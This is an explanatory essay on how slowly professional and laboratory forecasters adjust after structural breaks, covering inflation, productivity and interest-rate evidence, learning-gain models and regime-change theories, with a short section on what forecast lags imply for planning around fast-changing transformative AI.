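# How fast expert forecasters adjust after structural breaks, and what that implies for transformative AI

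## What a structural break is and how slow adjustment is measured

In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed how it ran monetary policy to bring inflation down. The economist Dean Croushore found in *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys Using Real-Time Data* (2008) that professional forecasters were slow to lower their inflation forecasts in the early 1980s, and that in the 1990s they still overpredicted inflation by about 0.7 percentage points.

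A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, so that relationships estimated from past data no longer hold. The period between two breaks is a regime. After a break, professional forecasters often keep erring in the same direction for a while. The recalibration lag is the time from the break until their forecasts are no longer systematically wrong. Economists have studied such lags in forecasts of inflation and productivity for decades. The question of how long forecasters take to adjust now arises for artificial intelligence too, because governments and companies plan around forecasts of this quickly changing technology.

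Much of the economic evidence comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a quarterly US survey that began in 1968 and that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took over in 1990. Respondents give single-number forecasts for many variables. For a few, such as inflation and output growth, they also assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes. Evidence on pandemics and AI comes partly from superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, which score many people on the same questions.

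### Breaks and one-off shocks

A level shift is a lasting change in a variable's average, as when inflation that has averaged 6% for ten years drops to an average of 3% and stays there. A break in trend growth is a lasting change of slope, as when productivity that used to rise 2% a year starts rising 1% a year. In a volatility break, the average stays the same but the swings around it become wider or narrower. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, adds breaks in the relationships between variables, such as how much unemployment falls when output grows.

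Temporary events can resemble each of these breaks. A sales tax increase raises inflation for a year and then drops out of the figures. A recession stalls growth, which later returns to its earlier trend. A calm market can have one turbulent week without becoming persistently volatile. SAS's *Detecting Outliers*, a manual page for statistical software, classifies changes by how long they last. An additive outlier affects one observation, a temporary change affects several, and a permanent level shift affects every observation from its date onwards.

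All of them look the same on the first day, and a forecaster using only the series needs later observations to tell a shock from a break. According to the manual for another software library, IMSL's *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting*, a standard algorithm for classifying outliers cannot classify one that falls on the last observation of the series. A forecaster may, however, know something the series doesn't contain, such as a policy announcement.

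Which kind of break has happened also determines what goes wrong with the forecasts. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, work this out for a simple model. With one explanatory variable it is

y = θ + β(z − κ) + ε

where y is the outcome, θ its long-run mean, z the explanatory variable, κ the mean of z, β the strength of its effect and ε noise. If the mean moves from θ to θ\*, every later forecast misses by θ\* − θ on average, and goes on doing so until the forecaster changes the estimate of θ. In the inflation example the average error is 3 − 6 = −3 points. Now let θ stay where it was while β and κ both change. The average error is still zero, and only the scatter of the errors grows. So a level shift produces errors in one direction, while other breaks can leave forecasts right on average and far less reliable than the forecaster believes.

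Researchers can miss a trend break if they score forecasts of growth rather than of the level. Castle and Hendry illustrate this with artificial data in *Seeing into the Future*. The growth forecasts look respectable, with only a couple of outcomes above the 95% range, but are slightly too low on average. The error accumulates, so the implied forecasts of the level are systematically wrong.

### Bias, calibration and coverage

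Forecasts are biased if they are too high or too low on average. They are calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Interval coverage applies the same idea to ranges, and a forecaster's 80% intervals should contain about 80% of the outcomes.

In an invented country, annual inflation over five years is 2.0, 3.6, 2.4, 4.0 and 3.0%, an average of 3.0%. Three invented forecasters each pick one number and forecast it every year.

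| Forecaster | Point forecast | Average error (outcome minus forecast) | 80% interval | Outcomes inside it | Stated chance of inflation above 3.5% | Years above 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | 4.0% | −1.0 | 2.3 to 5.7% | 4 of 5 | 65% | 2 of 5 |
| Blake | 3.0% | 0.0 | 2.5 to 3.5% | 1 of 5 | 10% | 2 of 5 |
| Casey | 3.4% | −0.4 | 2.9 to 3.9% | 2 of 5 | 40% | 2 of 5 |

Avery's intervals have the right coverage only because they are wide enough to absorb a forecast that is a full point too high. Blake has removed the bias entirely and still misses four outcomes out of five. Casey gives exactly the right probability to inflation above 3.5%, with a biased point forecast and intervals that are too narrow. (Five years would be far too few to judge a real forecaster.)

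Forecasts can also look well calibrated over a long record because their errors offset each other. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulate a forecaster who assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are centered half a unit too high, another's are centered half a unit too low, and the third's are centered correctly but spread too wide. Every forecast is therefore faulty, yet after 10,000 rounds the usual calibration check, which records where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution, detects almost nothing wrong.

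Averaging real forecasts over decades can hide errors in opposite directions. In Croushore's data, the average SPF inflation error from 1971 to 2006 is −0.007 percentage points, or almost zero, but forecasters underpredicted inflation in the 1970s and overpredicted it in the 1990s.

Real forecasters tend to resemble Blake. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley examined 16,559 SPF forecasts and found that forecasters were on average 53% confident of being right but were right 23% of the time. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024), a summary of the same research, adds that there was little sign of optimistic bias. Overconfidence is also found outside economics. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*,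 by Soll, Palley and colleagues, notes that people's 90% intervals contain the truth as little as 50% of the time.

Whether forecasters are overconfident depends heavily on how far ahead they are forecasting. Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed, in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), divided SPF forecasters' squared errors by the variance they had stated. The ratio should average one if forecasters state their uncertainty accurately, and a higher ratio means they were overconfident. It was between two and four for forecasts one to two years ahead, but below one for forecasts less than a year ahead, where forecasters were slightly too cautious. The estimates for long horizons are imprecise, and for inflation they never rule out a ratio of one.

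A forecaster who was overconfident before a break will probably be overconfident after it too, so only how much worse they do than before the break can count as slow adjustment.

### The parts of the lag

A forecaster has to notice the break, revise the forecast, and widen or narrow the stated uncertainty. These can happen at quite different speeds.

Forecasters learn of their errors only after a delay. Croushore (1998), in *Evaluating Inflation Forecasts*, points out that someone who forecasts inflation a year ahead does not find out about an error for more than a year, because the final data come out some time after the year ends. Shorter forecasts reveal errors sooner, but they are also more affected by temporary noise.

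A forecaster who notices the misses may still expect them to stop, or may rely on a model that assumes they will. Most standard economic models pull forecasts back towards a long-run mean or path, and after a shift they pull towards the old one. Castle and Hendry plot a long series of forecasts of US output, each extending eight quarters ahead. At the start of the 2008 recession, one forecast after another points up towards the former path while output falls, so the chart looks like the spines of a hedgehog. The large errors persist until near the bottom of the recession.

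Forecasters can also be slow to adjust their stated uncertainty, which has to be measured separately from their central forecasts. SPF forecasters' uncertainty about output growth drifted down from the 1980s to the early 1990s, which Del Negro reads as gradual learning that the economy had become calmer. These forecasters were too slow to become more confident. Between 2020 and 2022, most forecasters raised their central inflation forecasts sharply, but their average stated uncertainty hardly rose, even though Gourio and Sarma, in *Forecasting inflation during the pandemic*, put the average forecast error in 2020–24 at about three times its pre-pandemic size. A researcher who looked only at central forecasts would have recorded some adjustment and missed that the ranges around them had stayed too narrow.

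Errors usually fade gradually, so it can be hard to tell when a lag ends. The half-life, the time it takes for half of the initial error to disappear, is often easier to estimate.

After people change their beliefs, they still have to change their decisions. In many economic models this happens at once, so households that realise their incomes will grow more slowly cut their spending in the same quarter. Institutions often take longer. A finance minister can accept in March that growth has slowed permanently and still be running last year's budget in December, and a legislature may need a year or more to pass a law that most of its members already favour. Forecast records do not capture this delay, so a forecaster may have fully adjusted to a break while the organisation they advise still acts as if it had not happened.

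### Why the lag is hard to measure

Measuring a lag requires the date of the break, which researchers estimate in hindsight. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews the standard approach, which is to compare every admissible way of dividing the series into regimes and choose the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. The calculation uses data from long after the break, which no forecaster had at the time. Even with this data, the date can be very uncertain. The method whose confidence sets most reliably contain the true date sometimes produces a set as long as the whole sample, and the older, shorter intervals miss the true date too often when the break is small.

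Estimates of how quickly beliefs adjusted to slower US productivity growth depend on the date given to the slowdown. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, dates a halving of trend growth to the early 1970s and infers from the behaviour of households and firms that their beliefs took up to three decades to catch up. Other economists cited in the paper place a large slowdown around 2006, in which case beliefs that shifted in the 2000s were roughly on time. Dating a slowdown is hard partly because a temporary disturbance that fades slowly can look just like a lower trend for several years.

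Simulations avoid the dating problem because the experimenter inserts the break. *SynForecast* (2026) describes such a test on 300 artificial monthly series, each forecast with and without a large level shift at a known date. A method that repeats last year's value for the same month was unaffected once the break was more than a season old. A neural network given only the last 18 months of data did much worse after breaks inside that window, but hardly any worse after older ones. A method fitted to the whole history showed a small, lasting loss of accuracy, though it handled a break six months back far better than the other two. So the speed of adjustment depends on the method, even among mechanical forecasters with a known break.

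The choice of cases is a second weakness. The oil shocks of the 1970s, the disinflation that followed 1979 and the inflation of 2021 are famous partly because forecasters missed them. A break that forecasters adjusted to within a quarter leaves no run of errors to attract attention, so an average lag taken from well-known episodes will be too long. It is safer to choose breaks by a rule that ignores how the forecasts turned out, or to test a whole survey period by period. Results can vary considerably with the period. Economists in the early 1980s, working mostly with data from the 1970s, concluded that the surveys were biased. Croushore found no bias when he extended the SPF data to 1996, but when he later tested rolling five-year windows, he found bias in the late 1980s and most of the 1990s.

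The measured size of a forecast error also depends on which edition of the data is used, because statistical agencies revise their figures, sometimes for decades. In Croushore's comparison, five-year averages of US inflation differ by as much as 0.7 percentage points between editions. The average SPF error he calculates for the 1990s from the figures available in 2008 is also 0.7 points, so part of it may be a change in measurement that no forecaster could have foreseen. Revisions are unlikely to explain all of it, since he also finds bias in the 1990s when he scores the forecasts against figures published soon after the event. Because of revisions, careful studies use real-time data, the figures as they stood at the time or shortly afterwards.

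Finally, a run of errors with the same sign can be bad luck. If errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, five in a row would share a sign about 6% of the time. But the errors of year-ahead forecasts made every quarter are not independent, because the forecast periods overlap. An oil shock in the second quarter of 1973 affects the errors of five successive SPF surveys, so a single surprise may explain the whole run.

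A stricter test is whether anyone could have corrected the bias at the time. Croushore tried this by adding the average error of the previous five years to each new SPF inflation forecast. This raised the typical error from 1.08 to 1.24 percentage points, and using all the errors since 1971 raised it to 1.44, though neither increase was statistically significant. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, applied a similar test to a wide range of published biases and found that correcting for most of them would not have improved forecasts. Persistent bias in professional forecasts of interest rates was one of the exceptions.

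Eva and Winkler accept that their test can miss a real bias that is stable over time. They think it more likely that the biases keep changing, as would happen if each break caused a run of errors that then faded. Croushore similarly concludes that forecasters probably learned about breaks gradually, and that an episode of bias had nearly ended by the time anyone could identify it. A recalibration lag therefore doesn't prove that forecasters were foolish. They may have been learning about as fast as the data allowed, but the people relying on them would still have had the wrong forecasts.

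### Transformative AI and the speed of change

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects, so a highly capable system that hardly anyone used would not qualify. A change on that scale would probably disrupt many of the relationships that forecasters rely on, such as the link between output and employment.

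The error caused by a lag depends on how fast the quantity is changing. If a quantity doubles every D months and a person's estimate of it is L months out of date, the true value is 2^(L/D) times the estimate. With a doubling time of ten years, a year-old estimate is about 7% too low. With a doubling time of six months, it is too low by a factor of four, and if an institution takes another year to act on it, the estimate will be too low by a factor of sixteen by then.

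Fast changes are easier to see, so forecasters might notice them sooner. Casini and Perron note that larger breaks can be dated more precisely, and an error of a factor of four should be harder to explain away than one of 7%. But to keep the error at 7% when the quantity doubles every six months, the whole lag would have to shrink from a year to about 18 days.

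## Why a competent forecaster can stay wrong for years

Economists often describe gradual learning with one rule:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × surprise

The surprise is the latest figure minus the figure the forecaster expected, and the gain is the share of the surprise that goes into the new estimate. Suppose a forecaster thinks productivity is growing at a trend rate of 1.5% a year, and this year's figure is 3.5%. The surprise is 2 percentage points, so with a gain of 0.1 the new estimate is 1.7%. With a gain of 1, the forecaster would adopt every new figure as the trend, and with a gain of 0, the estimate would never change.

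### Choosing the gain

A forecaster should use a high gain if the trend moves a lot and the yearly figures contain little noise. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, who fitted the rule to productivity forecasts, start from two equations:

growth in year t = g_t + ε_t

g_t = g_{t−1} + ν_t

Here g is the trend, ε is noise that lasts one year, and ν is the change in the trend. The signal-to-noise ratio φ is the variance of ν divided by the variance of ε.

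Let P be the variance of the forecaster's error about the trend just before a new figure arrives. The best gain is λ = P/(P + σ²_ε), the share of the expected squared surprise that comes from a wrong trend estimate and not from noise. Updating shrinks the variance to (1−λ)P, and the next change in the trend adds σ²_ν to it. Eventually the two effects balance, which means that λP = σ²_ν. Putting the two equations together gives λ²/(1−λ) = φ, and solving for λ gives the steady-state gain:

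λ = (φ/2)(−1 + √(1 + 4/φ))

If changes in the trend are as large as the noise, φ is 1 and the gain is 0.62. Productivity figures are much noisier. Edge and colleagues mainly use an annual gain of 0.115, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.015, or yearly trend changes about an eighth as large as the noise. They also try 0.08 and 0.22 because the right value is uncertain. One estimate they cite has a 90% confidence interval that includes zero.

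After a single lasting change in the trend, each update removes a share λ of the remaining error on average. A fraction (1−λ)^n is left after n years, and the half-life is ln(0.5)/ln(1−λ). For a 1.5-point rise in trend growth, the average errors are:

| Annual gain | Half-life | Error after 5 years | Error after 10 years | Years until the error is below 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 8.3 years | 1.0 points | 0.7 points | 33 |
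| 0.115 | 5.7 years | 0.8 points | 0.4 points | 23 |
| 0.22 | 2.8 years | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | 11 |

A forecaster with a gain (λ) of 0.5 would halve the error every year, but would also react more to noise. Even if the trend never moved, the estimate would vary around it with a standard deviation of σ_ε√(λ/(2−λ)). With noise (σ_ε) of 1.5 points, that is 0.87 points for a gain of 0.5 and 0.37 points for a gain of 0.115.

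So a low gain is sensible if the trend drifts slowly, but it works badly just after a large break. With noise of 1.5 points, a gain of 0.115 is best when the trend typically moves by about 0.18 points a year. A forecaster who believed that would consider a 1.5-point jump in one year practically impossible, because it would be an eight-standard-deviation event.

### When the quantity keeps moving

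If the trend rises by δ every year instead of jumping once, the forecaster never catches up. Each year the gap first widens by δ, and the update then removes a share λ of it, so the error e follows

e_t = (1−λ)(e_{t−1} + δ)

and settles at (1−λ)δ/λ. With a gain of 0.115 that is about 7.7δ. If trend growth rises by 0.2 points a year, the estimate ends up about 1.5 points too low and stays there. The forecaster looks responsive the whole time, because the estimate also goes up by 0.2 points a year on average.

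The fix is to estimate δ as well and add it to the estimate every year. But δ can change too, and noise makes a change in δ even harder to detect than a change in the trend.

The same arithmetic applies to exponential growth, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises by a constant amount each period. A forecaster who applies the simple rule to the logarithm ends up (1−λ)/λ periods behind. For example, a monthly gain of 0.077 produces a lag of 12 months. If the quantity doubles every 4 months, the formula in the previous section shows that this lag makes the estimate too low by a factor of 2³ = 8.

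A forecaster can also know today's level exactly but have an outdated estimate of the growth rate. Suppose the doubling time has fallen from 8 months to 4 and a forecaster still uses 8. Their estimate for today is right, but their forecast is too low by a factor of 2.8 for a year from now and by a factor of 8 for two years from now.

### Forecasters who assume stability

Qiu (2026), in *Mislearning of Factor Risk Premia under Structural Breaks*, models an investor estimating the extra return on a certain type of share. This return drifts and occasionally jumps, but the investor underestimates the drift and doesn't think jumps happen. The investor's gain, the weight given to new data, is therefore too small. Qiu proves that after a jump the investor's estimates stay biased for several periods, and that the bias lasts longer the more stable the investor assumes the return to be.

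Qiu does not model how the investor might notice and change the mistaken assumption, which is an obvious objection. Qiu justifies leaving this out by arguing that people tend to neglect unlikely events, and that learning how often breaks happen takes much longer than learning the current average.

An invented example shows why this is plausible. One forecaster expects surprises with a standard deviation of 1, and a second, who allows for breaks, expects a standard deviation of 2. An outcome that exactly matches the forecast is twice as likely if the first forecaster is right, while a surprise of 3 is about 15 times as likely if the second is right. Four periods without any surprise therefore cancel the evidence from one big surprise (2⁴ = 16). If breaks come decades apart, the forecaster who ignores them will have the better record most of the time.

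Qiu uses the logarithm of a ratio like this one to measure how badly the stable model is doing, and tests the measure on share returns. In the main data sets, high values tended to precede higher long-run returns. In a wider collection of trading strategies, they were more strongly linked to later losses and instability. This is indirect evidence about learning, because Qiu infers investors' beliefs from returns rather than from recorded forecasts.

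### Learning about the long run

Forecasters can also be slow without making this kind of mistake. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, simulate forecasters who have the right type of model and follow Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities when evidence arrives. These forecasters don't know the model's parameters and have to learn them from the data.

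The first application is the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, which are short-term US government debt. The rate y is the sum of a permanent part μ and a temporary part x:

y_t = μ_t + x_t

μ_t = μ_{t−1} + √γ σ η_t

x_t = ρ x_{t−1} + √(1−γ) σ ω_t

The terms η and ω are random shocks, and σ sets their overall size. The parameter γ is the share of the shocks' variance that is permanent, and ρ determines how slowly the temporary part fades. The best forecast h quarters ahead is μ_t + ρ^h x_t. A forecaster who thinks γ and ρ are low will therefore keep predicting that the rate will soon return to its earlier level.

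The simulated forecasters start in 1951, when an agreement with the Treasury freed the Federal Reserve from holding interest rates down, and then learn from actual interest rates. Farmer and colleagues search for the initial beliefs that best reproduce the errors in SPF forecasts from 1981 to 2019. In the best fit, ρ is around 0.76, so a temporary shock halves within about eight months, and only about 9% of the variance is permanent.

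That view would have been reasonable in 1951. Outside wartime, the United States had been on a gold or silver standard for most of its history, and long-term British government bonds had not yielded more than 6% since at least 1727. Interest rates then rose for about three decades and fell for almost four, which was unprecedented.

With these beliefs, the simulated forecasters make much the same errors as the real ones. SPF forecasts four quarters ahead were too high by 0.70 points on average, and the simulated ones by 0.51. When the Federal Reserve cut rates in 1985–87, 1991–93 and 2001–03, both groups repeatedly predicted that rates would soon rise. When rates did rise, as in 1994, both expected them to rise more slowly than they did.

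The simulation also reproduces a puzzle in the bond market. In US data from 1961 to 2019, long-term bond yields tended to fall after they had been unusually far above short-term ones. They should rise according to a simple theory in which a long-term yield is the average of expected short-term rates plus a constant. Yields calculated from the simulated forecasts also fall, because the forecasters keep lowering their estimate of the long-run rate. Bond investors have a lot of money at stake, so this suggests that slow learning is not just carelessness in filling in surveys. The traditional explanation of the puzzle, however, is that the compensation investors demand for risk changes over time.

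The second application is to the economic growth forecasts that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) provides to the US Congress. The simulated forecasters start in 1959 and see growth figures as the government first published them. They have to work out how much of each change in output is permanent.

Between 1976 and 2019, when the CBO forecast one more percentage point of growth for one year ahead, actual growth was 0.94 points higher on average. For three years ahead the figure was 0.03 points, and for four and five years ahead it was about −0.4, so growth tended to be lower when the CBO had forecast higher growth. The simulated forecasts similarly lose their value at long horizons. Both the CBO and the simulated forecasters predicted too little growth in the late 1990s and too much after the 2008 recession. But the simulated forecasts match the CBO's less closely for growth than for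 interest rates. Two years ahead, the simulated growth forecasts are too high by 1.65 points on average, while the CBO's were too high by only 0.27.

Farmer and colleagues chose the initial beliefs to match the errors, adjusting four numbers for interest rates and six for growth, so a fairly good fit is not surprising. It is more informative that the fit did not require extreme beliefs. These beliefs also did not make the simulated forecasters much less accurate. Their typical error is practically the same when they start with almost no opinion about γ and ρ, and with either set of initial beliefs it is about 3% smaller than the SPF's.

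To find out how long learning takes, Farmer and colleagues simulate 500 interest-rate histories, each almost 70 years long, with a true ρ of 0.95 and a true γ of 0.3. Forecasters who start with estimates that are much too low are still far from the true values at the end. This is partly because a high ρ and a high γ both make interest rates persistent, so forecasters can't tell which to raise. If the researchers remove the permanent part, forecasters learn ρ faster but still need decades.

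Initial beliefs also determine the direction of the errors. Forecasters who start with the right values make no systematic errors, while those who start by overestimating persistence react too strongly to each change and then have to reverse course. Slow learning about the long run can therefore produce either underreaction or overreaction.

The 70-year result depends on the forecasters starting out confident in a value of ρ that is far from the true one. Their initial estimate is around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts the true value more than five standard deviations away. In the application to real interest rates, the estimate only had to move from 0.76 to about 0.9. A forecaster with the wrong parameters can also still follow the current level of μ fairly quickly, so the forecasts are not as far off as the parameters. The simulation shows that learning can take this long,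 but SPF forecasters may need much less time.

Forecasters learn faster when a variable isn't very persistent or when it repeats a regular pattern, as the weather does. They can also learn from sources other than past data. From 2012 to 2015 the SPF forecasts departed from the simulated ones because the Federal Reserve had said it would keep rates near zero for several years, and the simulation didn't include that information.

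The parameters in these simulations never change. If they did, learning would restart after each break, and Farmer and colleagues think it might continue for centuries.

### Other explanations for persistent errors

Several other theories predict long runs of errors, but they differ on how individual forecasts and disagreement among forecasters should change after a break.

| Explanation | Errors after a break | Disagreement |
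|---|---|---|
| Sticky information: people update only occasionally | The average forecast lags, but people who have updated are right on average | Jumps, then fades |
| Noisy information: people update constantly from imperfect signals | The average forecast lags, but nobody's own revisions predict their errors | Need not change |
| A filter that assumes no breaks | Everyone errs in the same direction, and the errors fade slowly | Can stay low if everyone shares the assumption |
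| Fear that the old regime will return | Errors have the same sign until it returns, and then there is a large error in the other direction | Depends on how much people's odds of a return differ |
| Unforeseeable change | Errors follow no repeating pattern | No fixed prediction |
| Herding | Individuals move too little | Smaller than the differences in their private views |

In models of sticky information, forecasters update fully when they update at all. Suppose inflation falls permanently by three points, and 40% of forecasters, chosen at random, update each quarter. The average forecast moves 40% of the way to the new rate after one quarter and 64% after two. If everyone agreed before the break, the standard deviation across forecasters rises from zero to about 1.5 points in the first quarter, then falls to about 1.0 by the fourth. In models of noisy information, everyone immediately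 moves part of the way, so a break can shift all the forecasts without spreading them further apart.

The average forecast behaves the same way in both cases. If it covers a share G of the distance, the remaining error is (1−G)/G times the latest revision. With G at 0.4, an upward revision of one point leaves the average forecast 1.5 points too low. Economists therefore test for underreaction by checking whether revisions predict later errors. *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us about Information Rigidities?* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2012) found incomplete adjustment in the average forecasts of consumers, firms, central bankers and professional forecasters.

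Sticky information fits professionals poorly, because almost all of them revise their forecasts every quarter. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, calculated that on average only 2% of SPF respondents left their GDP forecast unchanged from one quarter to the next, and 7% left their consumer price forecast unchanged. Farmer and colleagues think noisy information is implausible too, because professionals follow the news daily and can look up the exact figures. But noise may also arise because forecasters rely on different industry contacts or pay attention to different indicators.

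#### Fear that the old regime will return

Economists call this the "peso problem", after the Mexican peso. For years before Mexico devalued it in 1976, markets had expected it to fall. Say inflation is 3% under a new policy and would return to 8% if the government abandoned it, and forecasters think there is a 15% chance of that each year. They should forecast 3.75%. Each year the policy survives, their forecast is 0.75 points too high, and if the policy is abandoned, it is 4.25 points too low. These errors average out to zero in the long run. But the policy has a 20% chance of lasting ten years, and a researcher who then saw ten forecasts in a row that were too high might conclude that the forecasters were biased.

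Lewis (1991) examined whether expectations of a switch in monetary policy affected US bond returns in this way during the Federal Reserve's 1979–82 regime. In an earlier paper, *Changing Beliefs and Systematic Rational Forecast Errors with Evidence from Foreign Exchange*, Lewis considered a related possibility for the dollar in the early 1980s. After US monetary policy tightened, people in the currency market may at first have doubted that the change would last and then learned that it would. Errors from this kind of learning should shrink as evidence accumulates, while errors from fear of a reversal can stay just as large for as long as the fear is justified.

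Hajdini and Kurmann (2024), in *Predictable Forecast Errors in Full-Information Rational Expectations Models with Regime Shifts*, show that regime changes produce predictable errors even for forecasters who know the true model and have all the information. When they estimate such a model on US data, the expectations it implies generally differ from survey forecasts. Regime changes alone are therefore probably not enough to explain what real forecasters do.

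#### Unforeseeable change

Forecasters in regime-change models know which regimes are possible and how likely each one is. Frydman and Tabor (2025) argue in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* that some changes have no precedent, so nobody can sensibly estimate how likely they are in advance. Even a rational forecaster would then make systematic errors, and the pattern of these errors would change in ways that don't repeat.

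Frydman and Tabor find that the link between revisions and errors in SPF inflation forecasts comes mostly from the 1970s. Between 1980 and 2019, the coefficient is only 0.07 and not statistically significant. When they let the data determine the dates of the shifts, the link is significantly positive only from the second quarter of 1972 to the first quarter of 1974. These results count against any theory in which forecasters always underreact to the same degree. But they fit temporary learning after a break about as well as they fit unforeseeable change, and the theory of unforeseeable change is hard to refute because it allows errors to change in almost any way.

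#### Reputation and herding

Forecasters may also publish numbers they don't quite believe. A forecaster who expects 2% inflation but sees an average forecast of 4% might give the two equal weight and publish 3%. When many forecasters do this, their individual forecasts react too little to news and the survey understates how much they disagree. A contest that rewards only the winner has the opposite effect, because forecasters then try to stand out and put too much weight on what only they know. Some may also avoid large revisions because they don't want to look inconsistent.

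Bordalo and colleagues doubt that incentives like these explain much. SPF respondents are anonymous, while Blue Chip publishes the names of the large financial institutions it surveys, yet the results from the two surveys are similar. If forecasters were smoothing their revisions, they should also underreact in their forecasts for the current quarter, but they mostly overreact.

### Do individual forecasters overreact?

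Bordalo and colleagues also raise a more general objection to theories of slow learning. They checked whether revisions predict errors in 22 series of forecasts from the SPF and Blue Chip. For the average forecast, the coefficient was positive in 17 of the 22 series, which indicates underreaction. For individual forecasters, it was negative in 14 series, significantly so in eight at the 5% level, which indicates that they tended to revise their forecasts too much.

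Bordalo and colleagues argue that when news makes an outcome more likely, people exaggerate how likely it has become. They call this diagnostic expectations and estimate that forecasters react to news about 50% more strongly than they should.

The average forecast can move too little even when each forecaster overreacts, because each sees only part of the evidence. Suppose the true value rises by 2 points and forecasters receive noisy private signals of the change. The correct gain, meaning the share of the signal they should add to their forecasts, is 0.4, but they overreact by half and use 0.6. A forecaster whose signal shows a rise of 4 points then raises the forecast by 2.4 points, when 1.6 would have been right. But the signals average 2 points, so the average forecast rises by only 1.2 and remains 0.8 points too low. In general, the average underreacts as long as the gain forecasters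 use is below 1.

Farmer and colleagues reply that the two accounts can be combined. Bordalo and colleagues add overreaction to a model of noisy information, and Farmer and colleagues would replace the noise with ignorance of the true parameters. They also note that individual forecasts of the Treasury bill rate look much like the average forecast. Four quarters ahead, individual forecasts were too high by 0.68 percentage points, against 0.70 for the average. Individuals underreacted too, though less than the average did. Bordalo and colleagues also found that individuals underreacted when forecasting short-term interest rates, and they acknowledge that their theory can't explain this.

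The reply works well for the Treasury bill rate, but short-term interest rates are one of the few cases in which individual forecasters underreact. The reply doesn't show that slow learning produces the overreaction found in most of the other series. Farmer and colleagues also leave disagreement among forecasters to later work.

Later work suggests that forecasters start from different views of the long run. Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025), in *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, used individual forecasts at short, medium and very long horizons and found that forecasters' long-run expectations differ and keep shifting. This supports the idea that forecasters try to separate trend from cycle. But they seem to use several variables at once, and Crump and colleagues regard single-variable models as misspecified, which would include the Treasury bill model.

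Overreaction may not be a stable trait either. Frydman and Stillwagon, in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, studied the inflation forecasts of 24 professionals and found that the link between each forecaster's revisions and errors changed over time. None of the eight versions of the behavioral and rational theories they tested predicts such changes.

The average forecast also lags less when more of the evidence is public. When forecasters see the same signals, each already has more of what the group knows, so the average forecast leaves out less of it. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that this is why average forecasts of some interest rates underreact so little, since anyone can see market prices. The coefficient is about zero for ten-year Treasury bonds, compared with 1.41 for inflation measured by the GDP price index.

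## Laboratory experiments on detecting change

When forecasters keep missing in the same direction, it is hard to tell whether they learned slowly or whether the data made faster learning impossible. Experimenters can separate the two because they set the date of the break. They can also calculate what an ideal observer, who knows the process behind the data and follows Bayes' rule, would believe after each new piece of evidence. Even the ideal observer will lag behind the break if the evidence is poor, so only the subjects' lag beyond the ideal observer's counts as slow learning.

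### Red bin or blue bin

In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005), a computer draws balls from two bins, one with mostly red balls and the other with mostly blue. Every series of ten balls starts with the red bin. Before each draw, the computer may switch to the blue bin, and if it does, it stays there until the series ends. After each ball, subjects state the probability that the switch has happened.

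The bins were split 60/40, 75/25 or 90/10, and the chance of a switch before each draw was 2, 5, 10 or 20%, giving 12 systems. The split and the chance of a switch stayed on the screen, so subjects had all the information they needed to work out the right answer. The 40 subjects, recruited at the University of Chicago, each judged 18 series and could win or lose up to ten cents on each estimate.

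The right answer takes two steps. Let p be the probability, after the last ball, that the switch has happened, q the chance of a switch before each draw, and b the share of blue balls in the blue bin. Before the next ball the probability rises to

p′ = p + (1 − p)q

and a blue ball then raises it to

p′b / (p′b + (1 − p′)(1 − b))

Suppose q is 20% and the bins are split 90/10. At the start p is 0, so p′ is 0.20. If the first ball is blue, the blue bin accounts for 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the red bin for 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability of a switch is therefore 0.18/0.26, or 69%. The same two balls mean something very different in the most stable and noisy system:

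| | 2% chance of a switch, 60/40 bins | 20% chance of a switch, 90/10 bins |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first ball | 2% | 20% |
| After one blue ball | 3% | 69% |
| Before the second ball | 5% | 75% |
| After two blue balls | 7% | 96% |

Massey and Wu compared each change in a subject's estimate with the change that Bayes' rule required, starting from the subject's own previous estimate so that an early mistake did not count again later. After a blue ball, the typical estimate rose by 8 percentage points when it should have risen by 16. Subjects reacted too little in 11 of the 12 systems. Their estimates moved 12 points instead of 23 in the system with the most likely switches and clearest signals, and 2 points instead of 6 in the most stable and noisiest system.

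The shortfall in points was larger in the first of these systems, but as a share of the correct change it was larger in the second. Massey and Wu's statistical model of the answers shows the errors more clearly. Its estimates imply that subjects treated 60/40 bins as if they were about 67/33, and 90/10 bins as if they were about 85/15. They also imply that subjects acted roughly as if a 2% switching probability were 3% and a 20% one were 10%.

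Massey and Wu's system neglect hypothesis is that people respond mainly to the signal in front of them and pay too little attention to the system that produced it. They will therefore tend to underreact when breaks are likely and signals are clear, and to overreact when breaks are rare and signals are noisy. The hypothesis does not predict whether people will react too much or too little overall.

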